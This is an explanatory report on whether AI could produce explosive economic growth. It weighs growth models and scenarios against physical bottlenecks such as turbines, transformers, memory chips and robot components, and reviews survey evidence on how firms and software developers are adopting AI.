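Many people expect AI to master cognitive work well before physical work. In *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, the neuroscientist Konrad Körding and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu argue that the gains would then level off, which they call intelligence saturation. They compare it to baseball, where a better brain helps a batter predict where the ball will go, but even a perfect one can't make his arms longer. Similarly, AI can plan a factory's work perfectly and still need machines to do it, and AI that designs new drugs has to wait for trials on human patients.

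A rough calculation shows how much output depends on physical labour, machines and buildings. Suppose a third of all costs are for cognitive labour, a third for physical labour, and a third for machines and buildings. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and cognitive work becomes free and unlimited, output rises by 50%. (At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, it rises by less than a fifth.) If all the cognitive workers then take physical jobs, physical labour doubles and output reaches twice its original level. If the stock of machines and buildings also doubles, output reaches three times its original level.

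Binder responds to arguments of this kind by saying that displaced workers can fill the remaining jobs. Körding and Marinescu agree that workers would move. In their model, this movement is one reason wages could rise at first and then fall, since each additional worker in a physical job has less equipment to work with. So Binder and Körding and Marinescu disagree mainly about how fast the amount of equipment can grow.

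Körding and Marinescu point out that American manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take an average of 25.6 months to complete. That is slow, but it doesn't imply that output stops growing. By Binder's rule of thumb, this construction time amounts to an average lag of about a year, which adds roughly three years to the first doubling in his model of the transition. As a reader commented under their article, Körding and Marinescu's argument also leaves out the possibility that AI designs robots, which then build more robots. If robots could do most physical work, saturation would be a temporary stage while the economy builds them.

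Körding and Marinescu's model can produce anything from an economic singularity to almost no effect, depending on how easily cognitive output can replace physical output. They think an outcome in between is most realistic. How easily this can be done probably varies a great deal between industries. Video calls, for example, replaced many business meetings but were a poor replacement for classrooms during the pandemic.

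### Five assumptions and nine objections

Moll and Imas accept that double-digit growth is possible in theory. They say it is easy to produce with the growth model that economists teach to undergraduates, by letting capital replace labour so that extra machines no longer run short of workers. Their doubts are about five assumptions that they think all have to hold in practice:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
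- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value.
- Technology improves explosively because AI automates research and development.

The cost disease also bears on the assumption about spending, which fails if people spend their extra income on land, on work too messy to automate fully, or on what Moll and Imas call relational goods, where the buyer is partly paying for contact with another person. A family that gets its car, clothes and food for almost nothing may spend most of its income on a house in a good location and a nursery with human staff. Machines might then make ten times as many cars with little effect on measured growth.

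Moll and Imas have bet money that real US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet ends early enough to be fairly safe even for someone who expects an industrial explosion. Binder estimates that the first doubling of energy output would take several years after full automation, so Moll and Imas would lose only if robots that could do everything arrived very soon.

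The five assumptions may not all be necessary. Binder's economy doubles every year with the methods of 2017, so it doesn't need explosive technological progress, provided robots can do the physical work. It also depends less on consumer demand, because most of what its factories make goes to other factories. But somebody still has to want to own a larger economy, and firms seldom build factories unless they expect to eventually sell something to people or governments. Binder's result depends even more on fast automation across the whole economy, including physical work, and most of the disagreement seems to be about that assumption.

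In their paper on explosive growth, Erdil and Besiroglu begin with the case for it. AI workers can multiply much faster than people, and if workers, machines and ideas all grow together, doubling the inputs more than doubles output. They then consider nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production, the difficulty of aligning AI and the possibility that automation will be slow. They find most of these unlikely to be decisive, but conclude that nobody should be highly confident of explosive growth. Their open questions include how strictly governments will regulate AI, how severe the physical bottlenecks are, how much superhuman ability is worth economically, and how fast automation could go.

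Several weak objections can add up to a strong one. If each of nine independent objections had a 10% chance of preventing explosive growth, the chance that none of them did would be only 39%. Likewise, if each of the five assumptions had a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be 17%. Both figures are probably too low, because the chances aren't independent. AI good enough to automate research would also speed up automation elsewhere, and robots could spread quickly through construction only if regulators had allowed it.

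Moll and Imas also look only 10 to 15 years ahead, while Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion is about this century. If weak links delayed growth by 20 years, it would come too late for Moll and Imas's period, but the delay would hardly affect Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Most of the models above describe decades or an unspecified future. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) looks only as far as 2030. They wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, which has an obvious stake in the subject. They divide workers into a cognitive group, about 62% of employment, and everyone else. In their model, AI affects only the cognitive group's tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. They present three scenarios without assigning probabilities.

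| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all human work that AI can affect in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people or firms use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
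| Unemployment rate in 2030 | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The first three rows determine how much AI raises productivity. To a close approximation,

productivity gain = 0.6 × capability × adoption × gain per task

where 0.6 is labour's share of income and the gain per task is in logarithms. For the substantial scenario this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%.

In the model, capability and adoption affect output only through their product. AI that can affect 60% of work and helps with a fifth of it has the same effect on output as AI that can affect 20% and helps with three-fifths of it. A rapid takeoff in capabilities would therefore not change GDP if the adoption rate fell in proportion. Korinek and colleagues put capability at 14% and adoption at 10% in the middle of 2026, so AI was doing or helping with 1.4% of human work. In the extreme scenario, that share has to reach 30% in three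 and a half years. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios arises after 2027, so GDP figures for 2026 are of little use in telling which one is under way.

In the extreme scenario, output per person grows by about 16% in the year to 2030, even without robots, so Moll and Imas would narrowly lose their bet. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, says this scenario would probably require self-improving AI and rapid adoption.

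The scenario's wages show the effect of weak links. Work that AI doesn't automate, such as construction and nursing care, becomes scarce relative to everything else, and pay in those occupations rises 34% above what it would have been without AI. Pay in cognitive occupations ends up 11.5% below what it would have been, and nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed. Korinek and colleagues allow for the difficulty of changing occupation, so displaced workers don't simply fill the remaining tasks as they do in Binder's argument, and many spend a long time looking for work. This lowers output during the transition but doesn't change what the economy could produce once they had moved.

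### How much capital is available

GDP rises by much more than productivity in these scenarios. In the substantial one, productivity is 3% higher than without AI and GDP is 8% higher. Most of the difference comes from extra capital, because AI needs computers, data centres and power to take over work from people. The assumption about how much capital investors supply is therefore important.

Korinek and colleagues model how the capital stock responds to its rental price with a single number, the elasticity of capital supply. An elasticity of 3 means that the capital stock rises by 3% for every 1% increase in what owners can charge for its use. They chose 3, half the estimate of about 6 from earlier research on household wealth, because that research describes adjustments that take decades.

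| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP gain, substantial | GDP gain, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6 | 9.1% | 37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | 10.0% | 43.3% | +30.1% |

Lowering the elasticity from 6 to 3 reduces the GDP gain from 37.2% to 32.4% in the extreme scenario, and from 9.1% to 8.3% in the substantial scenario. The effect on wages is larger. When capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it, and at an elasticity of 1 the average wage in the extreme scenario is lower than it would be without AI.

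The model has no construction lag, so capital appears as soon as the return on it rises. The small effect on GDP therefore doesn't show that physical inertia hardly matters. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56% larger than without AI. The model starts with capital worth about three and a half years of output, so the extra capital is worth almost two years of GDP. Building it between the middle of 2026 and the start of 2030 would take roughly half of GDP every year, on top of the 18% or so that now goes to private investment.

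Korinek and colleagues defend a fairly high elasticity by arguing that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which firms can finance on world markets and build in a year or two. Foreign investors could pay for some of it, but with an elasticity of 1 the extreme scenario still needs extra investment worth about a third of GDP a year. The substantial scenario needs around 14%, which looks more feasible but would nearly double private investment. This alone probably makes the extreme scenario too fast, unless AI needs much less capital to do a person's work than the model assumes.

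The scenarios may be too cautious in other respects. They leave out robots, and AI barely speeds up invention in them. The stock of ideas in the extreme scenario is only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would be without AI, partly because research still depends on physical tasks. Korinek and colleagues say this is likely a lower bound, and more than one economist who reviewed the work for Anthropic thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Some reviewers regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already fell short of what the data show.

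Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, treats investment differently in its GATE model, which Ege Erdil and colleagues published in 2025. GATE combines a growth model with a model of how computing power and better algorithms let AI take over more tasks. Investors choose how much to spend on computing and on other capital. Adjustment costs spread this investment over several years but don't lower the limit that the remaining human tasks place on output.

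Korinek and colleagues set AI's abilities in advance for each scenario, so a shortage of capital in their model can reduce output but not AI's abilities. In GATE, AI's abilities depend on how much computing investors have paid for, so anything that makes data centres slower or more expensive to build delays both the capabilities takeoff and the impact takeoff.

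## How fast can robots, power plants and chips be built now?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's count after their first-quarter results. Much of this money goes into data centres for AI. Buyers this rich and impatient are rare in peacetime, so the build-out is a good test of how fast physical production can expand when money is hardly a constraint.

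Slow construction, a backlog at the turbine factory, or a wait for permission to connect to the grid can delay a new data centre. A company that can finish a building in four months may still wait four years for a turbine.

### Construction times

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, got 100,000 chips running at its Colossus data centre in Memphis within 122 days in 2024, and doubled the number in another 92. It started with an empty appliance factory, and it used gas turbines on trailers while it waited for a larger grid connection.

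| Project | Starting point | Time to completion or first operation |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, first 100,000 chips | Empty factory | 4 months |
| Tesla's robot line in Fremont, California | Car assembly line | 5½ months |
| Tesla's car plant in Shanghai | Bare land | 8 months |
| Ford's Louisville plant, refitted for electric cars | Working car plant | 8–10 months |
| Average large American factory project | Mixed | 26 months |
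| TSMC's chip plant in Kumamoto, Japan | Bare land | 32 months |
| TSMC's first chip plant in Arizona | Bare land | about 3½ years |
| Vogtle 3, a nuclear reactor in Georgia | Existing nuclear site | 10 years |

The times for Shanghai and Louisville come from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026). Its eight months for Shanghai is consistent with the better-known figure of 168 days if those were working days. Denain and Rivière think building a robot factory in China would take six to nine months if demand were massive and cost did not matter, compared with the usual ten to twelve. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more, but refitting a car plant could cut that to six to ten months.

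Chip plants take much longer because the building is only part of the work. Builders worked around the clock at Kumamoto and finished the building in under two years. TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer of chips, then needed most of another year to install the machines and get them producing working chips reliably. In Arizona it also struggled to find people who knew how to install the equipment. TSMC's head, C. C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that a new plant takes two to three years, so the $52–56 billion the company planned to invest that year would add almost nothing to that year's output.

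AI data centres are quicker. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest ones take between one and about three and a half years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, which is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. At the time, it expected xAI's second site, Colossus 2, to get there as early as February 2026. In Epoch's ranking of September 2026, Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Even the fastest builder was therefore more than six months behind a forecast that had looked only a few months ahead. (Epoch infers these figures largely from satellite images and permits, so part of the gap may be measurement error.)

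### Turbines, transformers and grid connections

A gas-fired power station takes two or three years to build, but the wait for a turbine can be longer. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova had about 80 gigawatts of orders and reserved production slots, and it expected to make about 20 gigawatts a year from the middle of 2026. The wait for a new customer is roughly

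wait = orders ahead in the queue / yearly output

which gives four years. GE Vernova planned to raise output to 24 gigawatts a year by 2028, which would cut the wait for the same queue to a little over three years. But if customers ordered 30 gigawatts every year, the queue would still grow by six gigawatts a year and the wait would lengthen despite the expansion. The queue is a one-time delay if demand jumps once and then stays level, but it comes back with each doubling if demand keeps growing.

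Turbine makers have reason to be cautious about expanding. Around 2000, American power companies ordered far more gas turbines than they turned out to need, and when orders collapsed, the makers had idle factories for years.

Transformers, which raise or lower voltage, are also scarce. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in mid-2025 at 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid. Before the pandemic, the wait was normally about a year. Workers still wind large transformers partly by hand, and few mills make the special steel for their cores.

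A finished power station also needs a grid connection. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American projects completed between 2018 and 2024 typically took more than four years to go from requesting a connection to operating, up from less than two years in 2000–2007. Nearly 2,300 gigawatts of power stations and batteries were in the queue at the end of 2024, more than the country's existing capacity. Most of these projects will never be built, as only 13% of the capacity that requested a connection between 2000 and 2019 was operating by the end of 2024. Developers file speculative requests because the queue is long, and the grid operators' engineers then have to study those too.

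Some builders avoid the queues by choosing different equipment. According to the US Energy Information Administration, American developers added 53 gigawatts of generating capacity and storage in 2025 and planned 86 gigawatts for 2026, nearly four-fifths of it solar panels and batteries. Factories, mostly in China, can supply both in large numbers. But a gigawatt of panels and batteries provides far less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of gas turbines could. Data-centre companies also buy smaller turbines, gas engines and fuel cells, which usually cost more to run but arrive sooner.

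### Memory chips

AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor. Micron, one of its manufacturers, estimates that making it takes about three times as much factory capacity as making the same amount of ordinary memory. Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix make nearly all of it, and shifting capacity to it left less for phone and computer memory. The research firm TrendForce estimated that contract prices for ordinary memory rose by more than half in the first quarter of 2026.

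Micron said in December 2025 that it could supply only half to two-thirds of the memory that several important customers wanted. It expected the industry to ship about 20% more memory in 2026. A plant it began building in Idaho in 2023 was due to produce its first wafers, the silicon discs that factories cut into chips, in mid-2027. Memory makers, like turbine makers, have been through a recent slump, losing billions of dollars in 2023 when prices collapsed.

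### What the extra spending buys

Spending at the four large firms was set to grow by 77% in a year. Physical quantities have grown at very different rates.

| Quantity | Growth |
|---|---|
| Computing power of all installed AI chips, since 2022 | about 230% a year |
| Capital spending at the four firms, 2025 to 2026 | 77% |
| New US generating capacity and storage, 2025 to 2026, as planned | 62% |
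| Memory shipped worldwide, 2025 to 2026, as Micron expected | 20% |
| GE Vernova's turbine output, 2026 to 2028, as planned | 20% in two years |

The figure for computing power is Epoch AI's estimate from January 2026. Computing power can grow faster than spending because each generation of chips does more calculations per dollar and per watt. It also grew from a small base, and chip makers could use a larger share of their existing factories for AI. American car makers similarly switched existing factories to war production in 1942, when they stopped making cars. Once most of the suitable capacity serves AI, though, supply can grow only as fast as new plants open.

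Spending also grows faster than physical capacity when prices rise. If equipment costs 20% more than a year earlier, 77% more money buys only 47% more of it. Some of the money also pays for sites that won't operate until 2027 or later. Estimates of the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity range from about $35 billion to $60 billion, with chips accounting for more than half. At those prices, the four firms' $725 billion would pay for 12 to 21 gigawatts if they spent it all on AI. Powering all of that with new gas turbines could take most of GE Vernova's yearly output, which customers in the rest of the world also want.

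### Robot output today

Nobody queues for humanoid robots the way data-centre builders queue for turbines. Present robot output is therefore a poor guide to how fast manufacturers could expand if robots became really useful. Denain and Rivière give these estimates:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
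| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3½ years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2¾ years |

Other counts are similar. According to Live in the Future's *Labor & AI*, citing the research firm Omdia, the Shanghai company AGIBOT shipped 5,100 humanoids in 2025, or 39% of the market, which implies about 13,000 worldwide. *The jagged frontier gets a body* (Asséo and Candelon, 2026) reports that China installed 354,000 industrial robots that year, or 59% of the world total.

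Denain and Rivière don't trust the six-month doubling time for humanoids. It's much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than to double from half a million, and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or publicity. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Humanoid Robots to Experience Uptick in Demand in China, U.S. Markets* similarly reports that most demand comes from subsidies and small trials, and lists unreliable hardware and a severe shortage of training data among the obstacles.

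Robots' abilities are also very uneven. At a competition in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, but it couldn't stop and crashed into the barrier. The winning time a year earlier was 21.5 seconds. Asséo and Candelon expect robots to handle parts on assembly lines within three years, restock shelves and serve customers within five, and help with general tasks at home in 10 to 15. Asséo helps market AGIBOT's technology in Europe, so he has an interest in robots selling well.

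Low demand keeps robots expensive, which keeps demand low. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the cost of a humanoid's parts at $30,000 to $150,000, and says suppliers won't invest in dedicated production lines while volumes are small. Binder assumes a complete robot costs $30,000.

### Where robots are cheaper than people

The most detailed comparison of robots with human workers is Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026). It covers about 900 American occupations and 19,000 tasks, weighting each task by how long it takes and how many people do it. Anthropic rated how well existing robots can do each physical task and how far the surroundings would have to be adapted to them. Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter* reports that Anthropic used its AI model Claude for some of these ratings. Anthropic then compared the yearly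 cost of using robots with what employers pay people for the same work.

Physical tasks take up 46% of American working hours. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) reports that robots can do 50% of these tasks only in places built around the machine, such as assembly lines, and another 24% in less controlled places, such as warehouses or streets. They can't do the remaining 26%. Employers would need new workplaces to get much of the benefit, as factory owners did when they bought electric motors.

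Robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. (A summary on Anthropic's website says 0.3% of physical tasks, which would be less than half as much work.) One of these tasks is packing by hand, where a robot costs $45,400 a year and a person costs $49,000. Robots cost between 3.8 and almost six times as much as human welders, cleaners and dishwashers. Cleaning robots are often slow and can do only parts of the job. Welding robots work well, but the job also includes moving heavy parts, climbing ladders and inspecting the result. Automating all of that costs about five times as much as a welder, according to 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*.

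Anthropic calculates that the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3% a year, which would leave them 70% lower. This forecast depends almost entirely on the rate. Prices would fall by 70% in less than 12 years at 10% a year, and in five and a half years at 20%. Minval Politika's *The Economist*, a Russian-language summary of an Economist article, says that one Chinese company's average humanoid price fell by 72% in two years.

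That company may have started selling smaller and simpler models, and the purchase price is only part of the cost of using a robot. Still, a rate taken from decades of ordinary industrial equipment is probably too low for a product that factories are just starting to make in quantity. Better AI could also reduce costs on the same hardware. If a cleaning robot worked twice as fast, each room would cost roughly half as much to clean.

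Even if robots were 20% cheaper, they would be competitive for only 0.8% of working time, according to the Korean report. Most physical jobs are far from the point where an employer would switch to robots, so demand could stay low for years and then rise very quickly.

### A sudden demand for robots

Denain and Rivière asked what would happen if AI suddenly made humanoids able to do most manual work. They assumed that demand would take off at the end of 2027 and that human engineers and workers would run the expansion.

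They first looked at how much demand shocks had accelerated production in the past. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year afterwards, so the annual growth factor rose 2.2-fold. For Soviet tanks, it rose about 1.4-fold. Applying this range to robots gives doubling times of 10 to 16 months for mature types, such as arms and drones. Drone output, for example, currently doubles every 33 months, or grows about 1.29-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 1.8-fold annual growth and a doubling time of about 14 months.

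The range from 1.4 to 2.2 leaves out the extremes. The war in Ukraine accelerated the output of small drones only 1.2-fold, while American synthetic rubber output went from no growth to 4.65-fold growth a year. By this method, output of humanoid robots would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

Denain and Rivière then counted parts and got lower estimates. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal reducers. The world makes about three million planetary reducers and two million cycloidal reducers a year. Either supply would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times output in 2025, even if nobody else used these parts. Screws, torque sensors and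 motors would become scarce at a million or more robots a year.

Manufacturers could expand the supply of reducers, which need precise machining but not the clean rooms of a chip plant. Chinese suppliers are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could increase supply 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. But that estimate considers only reducers. Factories also have to open on time, and building them would take up much of 2028. Denain and Rivière regard 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 as clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million as plausible. Output above 15 million would need unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands.

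Hands could add many parts to a robot because each finger joint may need its own motor and gears. The current version of Tesla's Optimus humanoid has about 50 actuators per hand, and if other makers followed, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. Better software could make some of these parts unnecessary. Denain and Rivière mention that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

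Denain and Rivière's estimate of factory space is less certain. They calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They start from RoboFab, a factory where the American company Agility makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year. They assume RoboFab could make about 6,000 a year, which is 60% of Agility's target and at least 12 times the factory's actual output. That is about the same output per square foot as a car factory's, so the assumption is reasonable for a mature product.

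They also estimate that these plants would employ 40,000 to 120,000 people. If the plants needed as many workers per robot as Agility plans for RoboFab, they would employ nearly 800,000. Large factories should need fewer people per robot, but staff could still be harder to find than the lower estimate suggests.

Binder's model of the transition has 20 million robots after about four years. Epoch's upper estimates would come close to that if output doubled again in the fourth year. If manufacturers made 1.5 to 3 million robots a year, robots themselves would be scarce for longer than Binder expects. Robots that helped build robot factories would shorten this period, but only after manufacturers had made large numbers of them.

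### Tesla's Optimus line

Tesla is an early example of a large car maker attempting this kind of expansion. The last Model S and Model X cars left the Fremont line in early May 2026, and on 21 October Tesla announced that it had begun making Optimus robots in the same space. That is slightly faster than the six to ten months that Denain and Rivière give for refitting a plant.

Increasing output will probably take longer than the refit did. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus el mismo día* (2026) reports that Tesla has published no production count and that the first robots will collect training data rather than do factory work. Tesla says the process is harder to scale than any before it, partly because humanoids have no existing supply chain. Musk wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes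 20,000 Units A Week* (2026), but he has warned that output will grow slowly at first. Tesla had aimed for about 5,000 robots in 2025 and fell far short.

Building 20,000 humanoids a week would mean about a million a year, twice as many as the world's present reducer supply could support, even with simpler hands than Tesla's. Musk's target therefore depends on suppliers expanding as fast as Tesla does, and McKinsey's account suggests that many will wait for large orders before expanding.

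### Which delays could shrink

Speeding up one part of a project helps only if the others are ready in time. If a data centre takes two years to build and its turbines take four to arrive, halving the construction time won't get it running any sooner.

Spending more is an effective way to speed up construction, as xAI and Tesla have shown, but it is less effective at shortening queues for equipment. A company can pay extra to get a turbine sooner, but another customer then waits longer and the total number of turbines stays the same. To increase the total, buyers have to persuade the manufacturer to build another factory, and the best way is probably to pay in advance or commit to buying for many years.

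Working day and night would raise output most in factories that still run one or two shifts. A plant that operates 40 hours a week uses its machines less than a quarter of the time, so reducer and transformer makers could increase output considerably before building anything, if they had the workers and materials. Chip plants would gain almost nothing because they already run around the clock. Construction crews can also work at night, as they did at the Kumamoto chip plant, but it still took 32 months to reach production.

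AI labour could help with work that depends on scarce expertise, such as designing a plant, scheduling its construction or finding out why a new chip line produces too many faulty chips. It could also redesign products to need less of whatever is in short supply, such as a robot hand with fewer gears or a power system that uses batteries instead of a turbine. This may be its most useful contribution, since a builder with a substitute doesn't have to wait for the scarce part. But AI can't make the substitute without robots. Partly for this reason, Forethought expects physical production to accelerate later and more slowly than AI's own abilities.

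AI could shorten the technical part of getting permission too. Much of the wait for a grid connection consists of engineering studies, which software could do faster, and AI could prepare permit applications in days. People could also use AI to flood grid operators with speculative requests, unless the operators charged enough to discourage this. The people involved would still determine how long hearings, lawsuits and political decisions took.

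## How fast are firms reorganising around AI?

American firms are moving quickly from having access to AI to using it, but far fewer have redesigned their work around it, and there is little sign yet of higher final output. A firm can give its office staff access to an AI model in an afternoon, whereas it may have to wait four years for a gas turbine. It uses AI when somebody does some work with the model, and it redesigns work when it changes jobs and procedures to suit what the model can do. Final output rises only if customers then get more or better products. In surveys, "adoption" often refers to any of these stages, although a firm can stay at one of them for years.

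### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's tracker of the results, shows that 17.3% answered yes in mid-November 2025, 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% at the start of October. If the share kept rising at that pace, about 0.7 percentage points a month, half of American firms would be using AI by late 2029.

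Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because the survey question has changed. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that use by that measure rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The broader question then raised the figure to about 18%, although what firms were doing hadn't changed. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an executive order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. In the next survey, 13.9% of firms didn't know whether they used it, up from 9.6%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share answering yes barely moved.

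The survey gives every firm equal weight regardless of size, so it understates the share of people who work at firms using AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison puts the average share using AI in recent months at 40.7%. The survey may also miss AI use that managers don't know about. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that 41% of individuals in another survey used generative AI for work in November 2025.

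A yes also doesn't show how much a firm uses AI. A company that drafts one email with a chatbot counts the same as one that runs its customer service on AI. Among firms that use AI, 57% do so in three or fewer functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms use AI, a far higher share than in the Census data, but the executives themselves use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

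### Redesigned work

The most detailed figures on redesign come from McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on this kind of change. Its latest survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), covered 1,719 people in May and June. Among those at organisations with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue, 40% said they were scaling AI agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps of work on their own), up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

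Although 80% of respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive, only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before. Part of the gap may be due to people overestimating their own productivity gains. But profit is also a poor measure of what AI has achieved. If every insurer uses AI to process claims more cheaply, competition may lower premiums until customers receive the gain and no insurer earns more than before.

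Tinkoff and colleagues classify 6% of respondents as "high performers", who credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and say it has brought significant value. Nearly three-quarters of this group have fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. The gap suggests that redesign helps, though the group contains only 92 people. The group sizes imply that roughly 420 respondents reported a redesign, and only about one in six of them was a high performer. So redesign may well be necessary for large gains, but it usually hasn't produced them yet. Success could also come first, since a firm already earning money from AI has more reason to reorganise around it.

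The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of small firms in a Goldman Sachs survey used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. The firms surveyed had all been through the bank's own training programme.

Deep reorganisation would probably change the number of people a firm needs, but few firms report such a change. In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment over six months, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Executives have also tended to expect change too soon. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. A year later, 14% said it had, and 39% expected it to do so in the next year. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey predict that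 AI will raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over three years, or less than half a percent a year.

### Two studies of software developers

One would expect reorganisation to appear first in software, because AI is good at writing code and the work needs no new buildings. Two studies from 2026 tracked what happened after developers began using AI.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within 12 months. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it is merged into the product. The company reached the target in the tenth month. In April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests,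 up from 21.2 a month in early 2025.

AI probably caused only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%, and the rest of the gain came as developers used it more. Other methods gave average effects of 14% to 42%, and developers chose when to start, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

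Checking the code became the constraint. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%. Developers undid merged changes no more often than before, which is somewhat reassuring, but that measure misses faults that take longer to appear.

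This company was an unusually good place to try AI, so He et al. treat their results as an upper bound for the industry. The company put no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools, and monthly spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. In McKinsey's survey, by contrast, a fifth of respondents said operating costs were limiting their organisation's use of AI.

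Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where programmers share and manage code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier, before the tool was in wide use. The table gives the change about five to seven months after adoption for autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and for interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the developer.

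| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases (versions for users) | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues add up the effects of both tools and of agents that work unsupervised, and estimate total increases of 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases. Part of each increase, including the one in releases, may be due to timing, because people often adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, made 23% more commits afterwards, though Docker itself may have caused some of that increase.

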